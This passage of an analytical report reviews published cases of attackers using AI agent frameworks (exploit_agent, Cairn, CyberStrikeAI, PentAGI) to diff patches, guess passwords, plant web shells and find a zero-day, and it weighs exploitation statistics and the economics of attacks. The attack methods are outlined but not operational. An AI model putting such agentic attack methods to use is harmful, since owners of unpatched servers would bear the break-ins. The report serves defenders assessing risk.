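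The case that matters most for unpatched servers is an attack system that Google's threat researchers found on an exposed server. They call it exploit_agent in the November edition of their quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the system used several language models to continuously compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

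Agents could already compare patches in tests, but this operator seems to have used the method on real websites, since the server also held data taken from victims. The operator appeared most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Other scripts on the server guessed passwords, explored networks from the inside and installed web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker return to a web server and run commands. One script deleted rival attackers' web shells, so the operator evidently expected to find servers that someone else had already broken into.

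It is unclear how much damage exploit_agent itself did. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*), and the operator could have obtained some of the stolen data by guessing passwords instead.

Somebody still had to set up the system and give it access to the language models. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack run by AI with no person involved at any stage, but Google, as quoted there, said only that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A comment in the system's configuration file, written in Russian, tells the user where to enter the access keys. Google based its view that the attackers speak Russian on comments like this one, and did not name a group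 or a state.

Even the narrower claim describes something new, since two months earlier Google said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. It now thinks other attackers are highly likely to use such systems, because these systems require little skill and can easily take in new exploits. Google also suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to work on N-days than to look for zero-days, because a patch limits how much material the model has to analyze.

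Google describes exploit_agent as monitoring for new fixes, but an attacker could run the same process on patches from the past ten years.

Attackers also seem to have used language models after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a system for managing an organisation's printers. Attackers had already used the two flaws together in late August 2026, before they were public. Once the details came out, security researchers built working exploits with language models within a day. Four days after the disclosure, GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations with exploits probably built using language models. In one organisation, the attackers went from a foothold to control of the whole network's accounts within minutes.

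The first attackers to hit PaperCut's customers had a working exploit before the disclosure. AI apparently helped other attackers catch up quickly. An owner who is slow to patch therefore faces more attackers, even if the flaw and the exploit are the same.

Many AI-written exploits don't work, though. Otto reports that after the makers of PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing useful, and AI had probably written them. A public exploit used to be a fairly good sign that a flaw was dangerous, but it is a weaker sign if anyone can generate and post a convincing fake.

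### Stockpiling exploits for known flaws

Google can sometimes see attackers preparing, partly because some of them use its own model, Gemini. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check whether demonstration exploits worked. Google thinks this gave the group a larger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

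Attackers used to lack the time to pursue many flaws that had no public exploit, but a group that can work through thousands of CVEs has less need to choose among them.

Other attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 real flaws reported to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016. The collection is meant to help a model recognise similar mistakes in code, and its age may make it more useful against software from those years. Some attackers also tested agents on deliberately vulnerable systems, apparently to make their exploits more reliable before using them on real targets.

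Google does not connect these preparations to particular break-ins. They are good evidence of what attackers want from AI, but weaker evidence of what attackers have gained from it.

### Ready-made frameworks

Few attackers need to build a system like exploit_agent, because they can download a framework that coordinates several agents. Some of these frameworks are made for authorised security testing. Cairn, one of the most widely reported, is a general problem-solving program that turned out to be good at breaking into computers.

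Google saw an attacker use Cairn during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Between late August and early October 2026, another attacker used a customised version of the PentAGI framework to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws. In May, Google had described a suspected Chinese group using similar tools to find and check flaws at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Scanning and checking are only the first steps of an attack, so the campaigns in Asia are weaker evidence of danger than an intrusion.

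A group of Chinese-speaking attackers got further with Cairn, gaining access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations, according to Mirko Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) was published the same day and appears to describe the same attacks.

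These attackers succeeded at roughly half their targets, but that rate is a poor guide to the chance that an agent would break into any one server. The targets were a short list of organisations, and an agent can try many machines and many routes at each one. This makes the rate hard to compare with that of ordinary mass scanning, in which nearly every attempt fails. The true number of targets may also be higher than 19, which would lower the rate.

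Some attackers use AI to steal passwords. CyberInsider, a security news site, describes a case from Google's September report in which a financially motivated attacker used several AI agents to build and launch a large-scale operation to steal login details. This took less than six hours. An attacker with a valid password can often get into a fully patched server, so patching protects against only some AI-assisted attacks.

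### Hundreds of thousands of targets in Asia and beyond

A long list of targets can make an operation look more successful than it was. In *Countering AI with AI*, Chen (2026) of Talos, Cisco's security research group, analysed 6,360 files that a group known as UAT-10147 had left on an open server. The files listed 656,857 targets, many of them in the Asia-Pacific region. The group was particularly interested in 20,427 of the targets. The files contained plenty of evidence of scanning, but much less that the group had broken into the targets or kept its access.

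Chen reconstructed in detail one operation against a Vietnamese government server. The attackers gathered information about the server and tried to get in with passwords. They also tried to exploit its web applications and ArcGIS, a map-publishing product. Chen describes these as attempts and separates confirmed events from those that appear only in the attackers' scanner output.

The files record some successful actions and many attempts with no confirmed result. Some attempts clearly failed. Servers rejected passwords, and exploits did not open the connection back to the attackers that would have shown they had worked. The group also failed to recover an encryption key, which would have required factoring a very large number.

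AI helped with large-scale scanning and multi-step break-in attempts. People seem to have stayed closely involved, and the files show how the group chose targets, tested exploits and changed its approach. Talos found strong signs of AI authorship in 209 files, or about 3%, while the rest were mixed or inconclusive. The server also held public exploits and lists of common passwords, which attackers used long before language models. AI seems to have helped the group attempt more, but not to have given it a reliable way in.

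### Thirteen minutes at an internet provider

Attackers clearly broke into an internet service provider in a case Microsoft described in December 2026. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) does not name the company. According to *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), the attackers ran commands through a custom PHP application on an internet-facing Linux server, then found the application's database login details.

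About seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered, the attackers were looking up subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes, they had placed web shells on three more of the internet provider's servers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). When direct outbound connections failed, they built a relay inside the network within minutes.

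These short times don't cover the whole attack. The first recovered command ran on a server that the attackers could already control, so the seven minutes exclude the work of finding the company and getting in, which may have taken minutes or weeks.

Microsoft linked the attack to AI through the attackers' infrastructure. The compromised servers communicated with an internet address that also hosted the control page of CyberStrikeAI, a framework for security testing. This shows that the attackers ran a copy of the framework. Microsoft says the evidence does not show how each action was carried out or how the operator and the AI divided the work.

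The attackers' behaviour also fits an AI agent. They collected data, spread to other servers and set up the relay at the same time. When an attempt failed, they often changed one detail, such as the account or the route, and tried again. One person would struggle to do this so quickly, but a practised team with its own tools might manage. Microsoft called the techniques "largely familiar".

Microsoft suspects that attackers used similar tools in seven other intrusions. The victims included a government organisation, a retailer, a national rail company and a shared web host, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026). Microsoft could not definitively link the intrusions to one attacker. The evidence that attackers used AI in these seven is weaker because it consists largely of their similarity to the attack on the internet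 provider.

How the attackers got in matters for old servers because a flaw in a custom application normally has no CVE, advisory or public exploit, and no outside software maker will patch it. Many companies have custom applications written years ago by someone who has since left. The intrusion shows that attackers using AI do attack custom software, although it doesn't show that AI found the flaw.

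ThreatBook, which acquired CyberStrikeAI in September 2026, stopped offering it in November because attackers were misusing it. That is unlikely to stop the group behind this attack, which had already replaced the CyberStrikeAI control page with a modified version of another framework during the preceding month.

### New flaws in attackers' hands

In May 2026, Google reported the first case it knew of in which attackers had a zero-day exploit that AI had probably helped develop. Several prominent criminal groups were planning to use it on a large scale. The exploit got around two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

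The exploit required a valid username and password, so it would have made stolen passwords much more valuable but would not have let the criminals into every server that ran the tool.

Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had long explanatory comments like those in teaching material, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score. Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The code seems to be convincing evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but it is less convincing evidence that a model helped find the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script.

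Google also argues from the type of flaw, an exception the developer wrote into the login check that contradicted the check's purpose. Ordinary testing tools tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and known dangerous patterns, whereas a language model can infer what the developer intended and detect the contradiction. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but people also find such mistakes by reading code.

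The evidence is better for a flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source program for marking up medical images, because investigators could read the agents' records. On 10 September 2026, Amazon's threat researchers found an exposed copy of Cairn, an AI tool, with records of about 48 hours of attacks on universities in East Asia outside mainland China. According to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026), Amazon could see the operator's prompts and a history of the agents' actions. The operator had supplied internet addresses and a goal, and the agents chose the steps.

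The agents' attacks failed for almost a day. They spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one machine. It had a database that required no password, but they could not use it to take control of the server. They also tried Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, on another service on the same machine, and failed. Next, they collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers. They then tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over six hours, but none worked.

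The agents finally got in through MONAI Label. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports that they found a path traversal flaw in its upload function that let them write files anywhere on the server. In a later session, they used the flaw to gain full control of the machine. The operator then stepped in for one session to give the agents a route into a second university's network and tell them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes the operator had used the same flaw to get into that network.

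The agents took about 11 minutes to go from studying the program's interface to writing files on the server. That figure has appeared in headlines, such as *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026), but it excludes the day of failed attempts. Even so, 11 minutes is remarkably quick for finding and first using a new flaw. CISA has since added the flaw to its KEV list.

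Amazon is highly confident that this was a zero-day, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). It found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of the flaw in vulnerability databases. Someone could still have known about it privately, but the agents' records make it more likely that they found the flaw independently. Amazon is only moderately confident that the operator had links to China, based on clues such as the language of the prompts and the time zone.

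The agents tried a poorly protected database, a well-known old flaw and thousands of passwords before they found a new flaw. One of those earlier attempts might well have worked on a server that nobody had updated for years. So finding new flaws may matter most against targets that have already fixed the old ones.

### How investigators infer that AI was involved

Investigators can be much surer that AI took part when they have the attackers' own records. In the MONAI Label case, the records included the instructions and the agents' actions, so Amazon could tell when the operator had intervened. The exploit_agent server contained the attack system, which shows what it was built to do but not necessarily how often it succeeded. The control page in the internet provider case links the attackers to an AI tool but doesn't show which actions the tool performed.

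Companies that run AI models can also examine how attackers use their services, which can reveal preparations long before an attack. However, each company can see only how its own models are used, and attackers can run open-weight models on their own machines. The operator of exploit_agent ran some models locally.

A program's style is a weaker clue. Explanatory comments and invented details can be strong signs that a model wrote it, but an attacker can delete them. Ordinary programmers also use AI, so AI-written code does not mean that an agent carried out the attack. Talos used language models to sort through 15 gigabytes of files and found the models good at summarising scripts and matching scripts to logs. Its researchers had to check the models' answers about AI authorship and the attackers' intentions much more carefully.

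A victim's logs are often the least helpful evidence of AI use. If an attacker uses AI privately to write an exploit and then runs it in the usual way, the attack may look the same as one without AI. Investigators may therefore miss many cases in which AI did the hardest work.

### Why careless attackers are over-represented

Several of these cases came to light because attackers had left their own servers open, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Skilled groups may be using AI more effectively without anyone noticing, or they may gain less from it because they could already write exploits.

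Autonomous attacks also tend to leave obvious traces, which Google says makes the current frameworks easier to detect, although it expects the frameworks to improve. A company that monitors its network would probably notice 30,000 failed logins, but the owner of a forgotten server probably wouldn't. Attacks on forgotten servers may therefore be missing from the published cases, even though they are the easiest to carry out.

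Counting exposed control pages gives some idea of how widely people use a framework, but not of how many servers they have broken into. One attacker may run several pages, and a page may belong to someone testing their own systems.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, all sell security products or services, so they have an interest in making attacks sound novel and urgent. Google said alongside its November report that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". But the companies also reported failures and limits, which makes their accounts more credible. AI models have also broken into outside systems during tests, but those incidents are poor evidence of what criminals choose to do.

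### Mostly familiar weaknesses

Matthews quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers are mostly still pursuing "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026) summarises an alert from 30 November in which CISA likewise said that AI frameworks make intrusions faster and broader but do not change attackers' methods. By then, the incidents had affected US federal, state and local government and critical infrastructure.

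The published cases broadly support Hultquist, but with important exceptions:

| Case | Way in, or attempted way in | Could a patch from the software's maker have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Flaws in web applications that the makers had just fixed | Yes, if the owner installed it in time |
| PaperCut campaign | Two flaws disclosed four days earlier | Probably |
| UAT-10147 | Web application flaws and passwords | Only against the flaws, and only if a fix existed |
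| Internet provider | A custom application | No |
| Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | A new flaw and a valid password | Not until the maker knew of the flaw |
| MONAI Label | A new flaw | Not until the maker knew of the flaw |

The table can't show how common each route is, because companies are more likely to write about an AI-discovered zero-day than about another attack on an outdated web application. Hultquist's team sees many incidents that never become case studies, so his judgement is probably a better guide to what usually happens than a count of these six cases.

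If he is right, AI raises the risk of running an old server mainly by leading more attackers to exploit flaws that its owner could have fixed. In the exploit_agent and PaperCut cases, the flaws were already public, and AI reduced the work needed to turn them into attacks.

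## Are unpatched flaws being exploited sooner or more often?

Case studies show what attackers can do with AI, but only statistics can show whether unpatched servers are in more danger overall. Several security companies publish a figure for the time to exploit. The three figures cited here differ widely, but they can all be right because they measure different things. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives minus seven days for Google-owned Mandiant, which means that attacks begin on average a week before the patch. Rapid7 (2026) gives five days, and Garrity gives 80 days for VulnCheck.

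| Source | Start | End | Type of average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Release of the patch | First known exploitation | Mean | 63 days in 2018, −7 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV list | Median | 8.5 days in 2024, 5 in 2025 |
| Garrity (VulnCheck) | Publication of the CVE | First evidence of exploitation, for flaws on VulnCheck's KEV list | Median | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |

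The least important difference between measures of time to exploitation is whether they start from a flaw's disclosure or from its patch. In an older Mandiant analysis published by Google Cloud, 59% of flaws were patched on the day they were disclosed, so the two starting points were the same for most of them.

The end points matter more. Rapid7's interval ends when CISA lists a flaw, so it would shrink if the agency listed flaws faster, even if attackers had not changed.

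The companies also include different flaws. Rapid7's mean fell from 61 to 28.5 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). A mean that short is possible only if the data contain hardly any old flaws. Rapid7 counted 146 serious new flaws exploited in 2025, and in a set of that size, a single flaw first exploited ten years after publication would add 25 days to the mean. VulnCheck includes flaws of any age, which is why its median is so much longer.

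### How an average falls below zero

Mandiant measures time to exploit from the release of the patch, so a zero-day counts as a negative number. If *p* is the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days, *a* is how many days before the patch attackers used them on average, and *b* is how many days after the patch attackers first used the others, then:

mean time to exploit = (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *a*

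Suppose that 70% of flaws are zero-days, which attackers first exploit 25 days before the patch, and the other 30% are N-days, which they first exploit 35 days after it. The mean time from patch to first exploitation is then (0.3 × 35) − (0.7 × 25), or −7 days. Yet an owner who installed every patch within a month would have avoided all the attacks on the N-days.

These numbers are invented, but a zero-day share of about 70% is realistic. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 (70%) of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analysed from 2023 were zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days in 2025, or 71% of the 127 exploited flaws Google recorded that year.

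Mandiant's mean fell from five days in 2023 to an estimated −7 days in 2025, although the share of zero-days hardly changed. Attackers may be exploiting N-days sooner, or they may be using zero-days longer before the patch, and these explanations can't be told apart from the published mean alone. In the example, a change in *a* from eight days to 25 would account for almost the whole fall, even if nothing changed for N-days.

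The mean of −7 days therefore doesn't describe a typical flaw. Attackers do exploit many flaws before a patch exists, but the mean doesn't show how many, or that a week is the usual lead. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a Mandiant guide for security teams, is misleading when it takes the mean to show that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists.

The mean time to exploit could also fall without attackers getting faster, if investigators get better at searching old records and find earlier attacks. Google Cloud notes that the date of the first attack is often not public and that earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

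### Why a faster start matters less for an old server

Time to exploit matters a lot to an owner who patches within weeks or months, but much less to one who is three years behind on patches.

Faster exploitation makes the biggest difference to owners who are moderately slow to patch. Suppose attacks on a flaw used to begin 120 days after publication and now begin after 80. A server left unpatched for three years (1,095 days) used to be open to attack for 975 days and is now open for 1,015, an increase of 4%. A server patched after 100 days used to be safe and is now exposed for 20 days.

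Zero-days matter to old servers too, but mostly after the patch comes out. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days in business software on internet-facing servers, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. One of them was in Microsoft SharePoint, a document-sharing system. At least two groups exploited that flaw before Microsoft released patches in late July, and three more did so afterwards. Mandiant's mean counts the flaw only as a zero-day, so it does not reflect the additional attackers that threatened unpatched servers after the release.

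The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, and that the flaw becomes less useful as more owners patch (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, 2024). Some attackers may then lose interest, but a server that still has the flaw is no harder to break into.

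### Are attackers using more flaws?

Google recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, more than the 127 it recorded in all of 2025, according to Markovic. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18.

These totals largely leave out old flaws because they cover only flaws both disclosed and exploited during the period (Greig, 2026, *Google*). For example, Google's total for 2026 would not include a flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in March 2026.

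Google attributes most of the growth to N-days. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, while the remainder, N-days, rose from about 2.5 to seven. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, which had 22; the other seven months averaged about nine.

The exploited flaws have also become more serious. Google counted 75 that it rated high risk in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 28 in all of 2025, or about four times as many per month. Google gives this rating to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably, usually on a wide scale, without major obstacles.

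The total may have risen because attackers had more flaws to choose from. The number published each month rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those eight months. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines public data on flaws, shows about 49,000 published in 2025, so Google's count of 127 exploited flaws for that year would be a similar share, about 0.26%.

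Neither percentage is very reliable. The figure for 2026 will probably rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws published that summer. The number of published flaws is also hard to compare between years. Many more organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, so some flaws that get one today would have gone unrecorded a few years ago. For this reason, Zero Day Clock never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number published.

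VulnCheck found a smaller increase than Google. It added 495 flaws to its KEV list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. Garrity reports that roughly 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

The earlier figures in that comparison must cover half-years, because VulnCheck's own breakdown by age lists 336 such flaws for the whole of 2025. The comparison would show that early exploitation had doubled only if those figures covered whole years.

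More recent data suggest faster growth after June. Zero Day Clock combines the KEV lists of CISA, VulnCheck and two European bodies, counting each flaw once. It recorded 852 newly listed flaws in 2025, or 71 a month, and 485 in the first half of 2026, or 81 a month. The 2026 total reached 674 by the end of August, so July and August added 189, or about 95 a month.

Two months are too short to establish a trend, and a flaw counts in the month when someone lists it, which may be long after the first attack. Still, the rise came in the same summer as Google's jump in zero-days. Conclusions based only on the first half of 2026 may already be out of date. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), for example, concluded from VulnCheck's figures that the threat level had not changed.

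### How old the flaws were

For an old server, a more useful question is whether attackers are going back to old flaws that nobody had exploited before. This is what one would expect if AI let them work through the large number of known flaws without a public exploit. The full version of Garrity's report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives the age of each flaw at the first evidence of exploitation. Since one period is twice as long as the other, monthly averages are easier to compare:

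| Age of the flaw | 2025 | Per month | First half of 2026 | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited on or before the day of publication | 256 | 21.3 | 116 | 19.3 |
| 1–31 days | 80 | 6.7 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 32–365 days | 228 | 19.0 | 156 | 26.0 |
| 1–2 years | 92 | 7.7 | 56 | 9.3 |
| 2–4 years | 117 | 9.8 | 37 | 6.2 |
| More than 4 years | 111 | 9.3 | 55 | 9.2 |
| **Total** | **884** | **73.7** | **495** | **82.5** |

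There is no sign that attackers are starting to use more of the oldest flaws. They were first seen using about nine flaws a month that were more than four years old, both in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. The monthly average for all flaws more than a year old fell slightly, from 26.7 to 24.7.

The growth was in flaws that attackers first exploited between one day and one year after publication. These rose by half, from 25.7 to 38.5 a month. Of these, the number first exploited within a month of publication almost doubled. Garrity describes early exploitation as steady, which hides this increase because the early group also includes flaws exploited on or before publication day, and those became slightly less common.

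The table also helps explain why VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80. It fell partly because attackers exploited more flaws within a year. But VulnCheck also added fewer flaws that were two to four years old, which would have lowered the median even if attackers had not become faster.

The share exploited on or before publication shows no clear trend either. It was about a quarter in 2024, according to a news story reposted by longform.social (2026), then 29% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026.

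The lack of a rise among the oldest flaws is some evidence that attackers were not using AI to exploit old flaws on a large scale up to June 2026, but it is far from conclusive. Anthropic's strongest model was only a few months old by then, and few people had access to it. Evidence of exploitation also tends to arrive late, and attacks on old flaws in unmonitored servers may never be reported.

The table also counts each flaw only once, when someone first finds evidence of exploitation, so it leaves out flaws that were first exploited before either period. Those are probably the most dangerous flaws to an old server. For example, the Apache Struts flaw that attackers used against Equifax in 2017 would not appear in either period, no matter how many servers attackers tried it on.

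### Counting flaws and counting attacks

Lists of exploited flaws count each flaw once, whether attackers use it against ten servers or ten million. If attackers mostly use AI to pursue known flaws faster and on a larger scale, as Hultquist thinks, the danger to old servers could grow a great deal without adding any flaws to a KEV list.

Which flaws get listed also depends on who is looking for attacks. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw on VulnCheck's list. Of the 495 flaws, VulnCheck saw 61 attacked on its own decoys, which are real vulnerable machines. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. A new source of reports can therefore make exploitation appear to increase when it hasn't.

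Honeypot data comes closer to a count of attacks. Zero Day Clock displays data from Shadowserver's honeypots for 1 to 7 September 2026. Attackers were still trying a 2017 flaw in PHPUnit (a tool for testing PHP programs), a 2019 flaw in Citrix's network equipment, and the 2018 Fortinet path traversal flaw that GreyNoise had also seen in frequent use. One week of data can't show whether such attempts are becoming more common.

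Shadowserver's honeypots have recorded attempts to exploit only about a quarter of the flaws in the KEV lists, including 45% of those in network devices but only 2% of those in operating systems. A flaw's absence from the chart therefore does not mean that attackers have stopped using it.

None of these data show what share of attacks use AI, because a request from an agent can look the same as one from an ordinary script. Researchers could plant instructions that only a language model would be likely to follow and count the visitors that follow them. This would miss exploits that AI wrote in advance and an ordinary program then sent to thousands of servers. Such attacks may be the more common kind against old machines.

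Companies that investigate break-ins also publish data on how attackers got in. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which covers its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions. Rapid7's figure for the same year was 25%, compared with 44% for attackers who used a valid account without a second login check. These figures count actual break-ins, but only at organisations that had investigators, and percentages don't show whether the total number of break-ins rose.

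### Is AI the cause?

Most of the fall in Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit came too early for AI agents to explain it. The mean dropped from 63 days in 2018 to 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023, which accounts for 58 days of the 70-day fall to 2025. The early experiments in which GPT-4 agents exploited known flaws date from 2024. More zero-days, or better detection of them, more likely explain the drop through 2023.

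Rapid7 and Mandiant, which both investigate break-ins, disagree about AI's role in the attacks of 2025. Rapid7 blames AI and automation for faster attacks, but its examples are mainly about gathering information, writing convincing messages and fixing malware. It also says that attackers' intent and sophistication have not been transformed, and that most successful intrusions still come from preventable weaknesses. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not see AI as the direct cause of that year's breaches. Neither company has published a way to separate AI's effect from that of other changes that year.

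AI is a more plausible cause in 2026, because attackers had stronger models and Google had started to find systems like exploit_agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) states that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. But Google is much more cautious about what caused the growth in N-days. Greig quotes it as saying only that "it is possible" that AI is making them easier to exploit.

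VulnCheck's age table fits that explanation, since the growth was in flaws exploited soon after publication, when a patch has just revealed where the mistake is. But other changes could have produced the same pattern:

- **More reporting on website software.** A third of the flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. Patchstack, a company that specialises in WordPress security, was the first to report 70 of the 495. Garrity links the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and two similar companies, which began issuing many more CVEs for these add-ons.
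- **More flaws to exploit.** Defenders using AI are finding and publishing more flaws. AI may therefore have increased exploitation indirectly, even where the attackers did not use it.
- **More sharing between attackers.** According to the story reposted by longform.social, Google sees signs that Chinese groups increasingly share exploits or develop them together. That would let a new exploit spread faster without any help from AI.

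A better test of whether attackers are gaining from AI would be to compare how quickly they exploit easy and hard flaws. In 2023, attackers quickly exploited a login flaw in a WordPress payments add-on once an exploit was public, because the flaw was simple and they could automate the attack. They took much longer to exploit a memory error in Fortinet's remote-access software, although it got immediate attention and also had public exploits. They had to get past several defences and work out an unusual calculation in the software. Agents have become much better at this kind of work, so if attackers are gaining from AI, the delay should shrink more for hard flaws than for easy ones. The figures from Mandiant, Rapid7 and VulnCheck combine easy and hard flaws.

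## How does cheaper exploitation change the cost of not patching?

Criminals who attack servers for money have to earn more from an attack than it costs. So far the statistics show no surge in first attacks on the oldest flaws, but a simple model of costs and earnings can show which servers should be in more danger as exploits get cheaper.

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) describes a thief who compares the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw with the total loot from every organisation that runs the same system. An organisation may therefore still be a target even if breaking in would cost more than the thief could steal from it alone.

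### When an attack pays

An attack makes a profit if

N(pv − c) > F

where:

- *N* is the number of servers the attacker can reach that run the software
- *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds on any one of them
- *v* is what the attacker earns from each success
- *c* is the cost of trying each server
- *F* is the cost of preparing the exploit, which the attacker pays once

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.3, *v* is $50 and *c* is $1. The attacker makes an average of 0.3 × $50 − $1 = $14 per server, including failed attempts. If the exploit costs $20,000 to prepare, the attacker needs at least 1,429 servers to make a profit. If it costs $500, the attacker needs only 36.

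A program that runs on 500 servers would be worth attacking at the lower exploitation cost but not at the higher one. Its users had been safer because few people ran it, even if it had many bugs. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also argues that attackers have concentrated on popular products because studying a program, building an exploit and checking that it works cost about the same however many people use the program. AI agents reduce these costs.

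The $500 is invented, but some measured costs are similar. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI audit of the Linux kernel in which each working exploit cost an average of $359 to develop, or $1,279 including the rest of the work. Those exploits only give more privileges to someone already on the machine, so an exploit for getting in from outside could cost more or less.

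How much *F* can fall depends on the class of flaw. If an exploit is already public, *F* is close to zero, and even a single server is worth attacking if *pv* is greater than *c*. AI can then increase the danger only by making success more likely, each server more profitable or each attempt cheaper. *F* can fall most for known flaws without a public exploit, because writing the exploit was most of the cost.

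For undiscovered flaws, *F* also includes the cost of the search. If the search costs $20,000, roughly the upper limit for Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, and the exploit another $500, the attacker needs 1,465 servers. Rarity would still protect a program that is expensive to search, but it would give much less protection to a small abandoned web application like the one Alderson tested.

### What changes for the owner

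The owner's expected yearly loss is the yearly chance of a break-in multiplied by the damage it would do. Only break-ins that an upgrade would prevent matter in deciding whether to upgrade. If a break-in would cost $100,000 and keeping the server up to date costs $6,000 a year, upgrading saves money when it lowers the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 6 percentage points.

The percentages in this table are invented too:

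| Main source of risk | Yearly chance before AI | Yearly chance with AI | Expected yearly loss | Is upgrading worth $6,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws without a public exploit | 2% | 10% | Rises from $2,000 to $10,000 | Not before, but it is now |
| Flaws with a public exploit | 60% | 65% | Rises from $60,000 to $65,000 | Yes, before and now |

An owner facing a 2% risk could reasonably have left the server alone, but the added risk from AI now justifies upgrading. For an owner already facing a 60% risk, AI adds five percentage points and $5,000 in expected loss, but that owner should have upgraded years ago. An owner who has not acted on a 60% risk probably doesn't know about the server or badly underestimates the risk, and five more points will not change that.

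Upgrading does not remove an unreported flaw that the old and new releases share. AI could make attacks through such flaws more common, but this would make upgrading more worthwhile only once the maker fixes the flaws in the new release.

### Attackers who avoid extra work

Some evidence suggests that the cost of new exploits has held attackers back. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied about two million records of attacks on computers running Symantec's security software. They theorized that an attacker with a working exploit keeps using it until too few vulnerable machines are left, and only then pays for another.

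The data mostly fit this theory. Attackers tended to use only one exploit for each version of a program, and they preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. When the researchers compared attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, both of which attackers used. The published exploit for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so it took almost no extra work to write. If AI makes many exploits nearly as easy to write, attackers may start using several flaws where they used to use one. In Allodi and colleagues' model, attackers exploit flaws at will only as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero.

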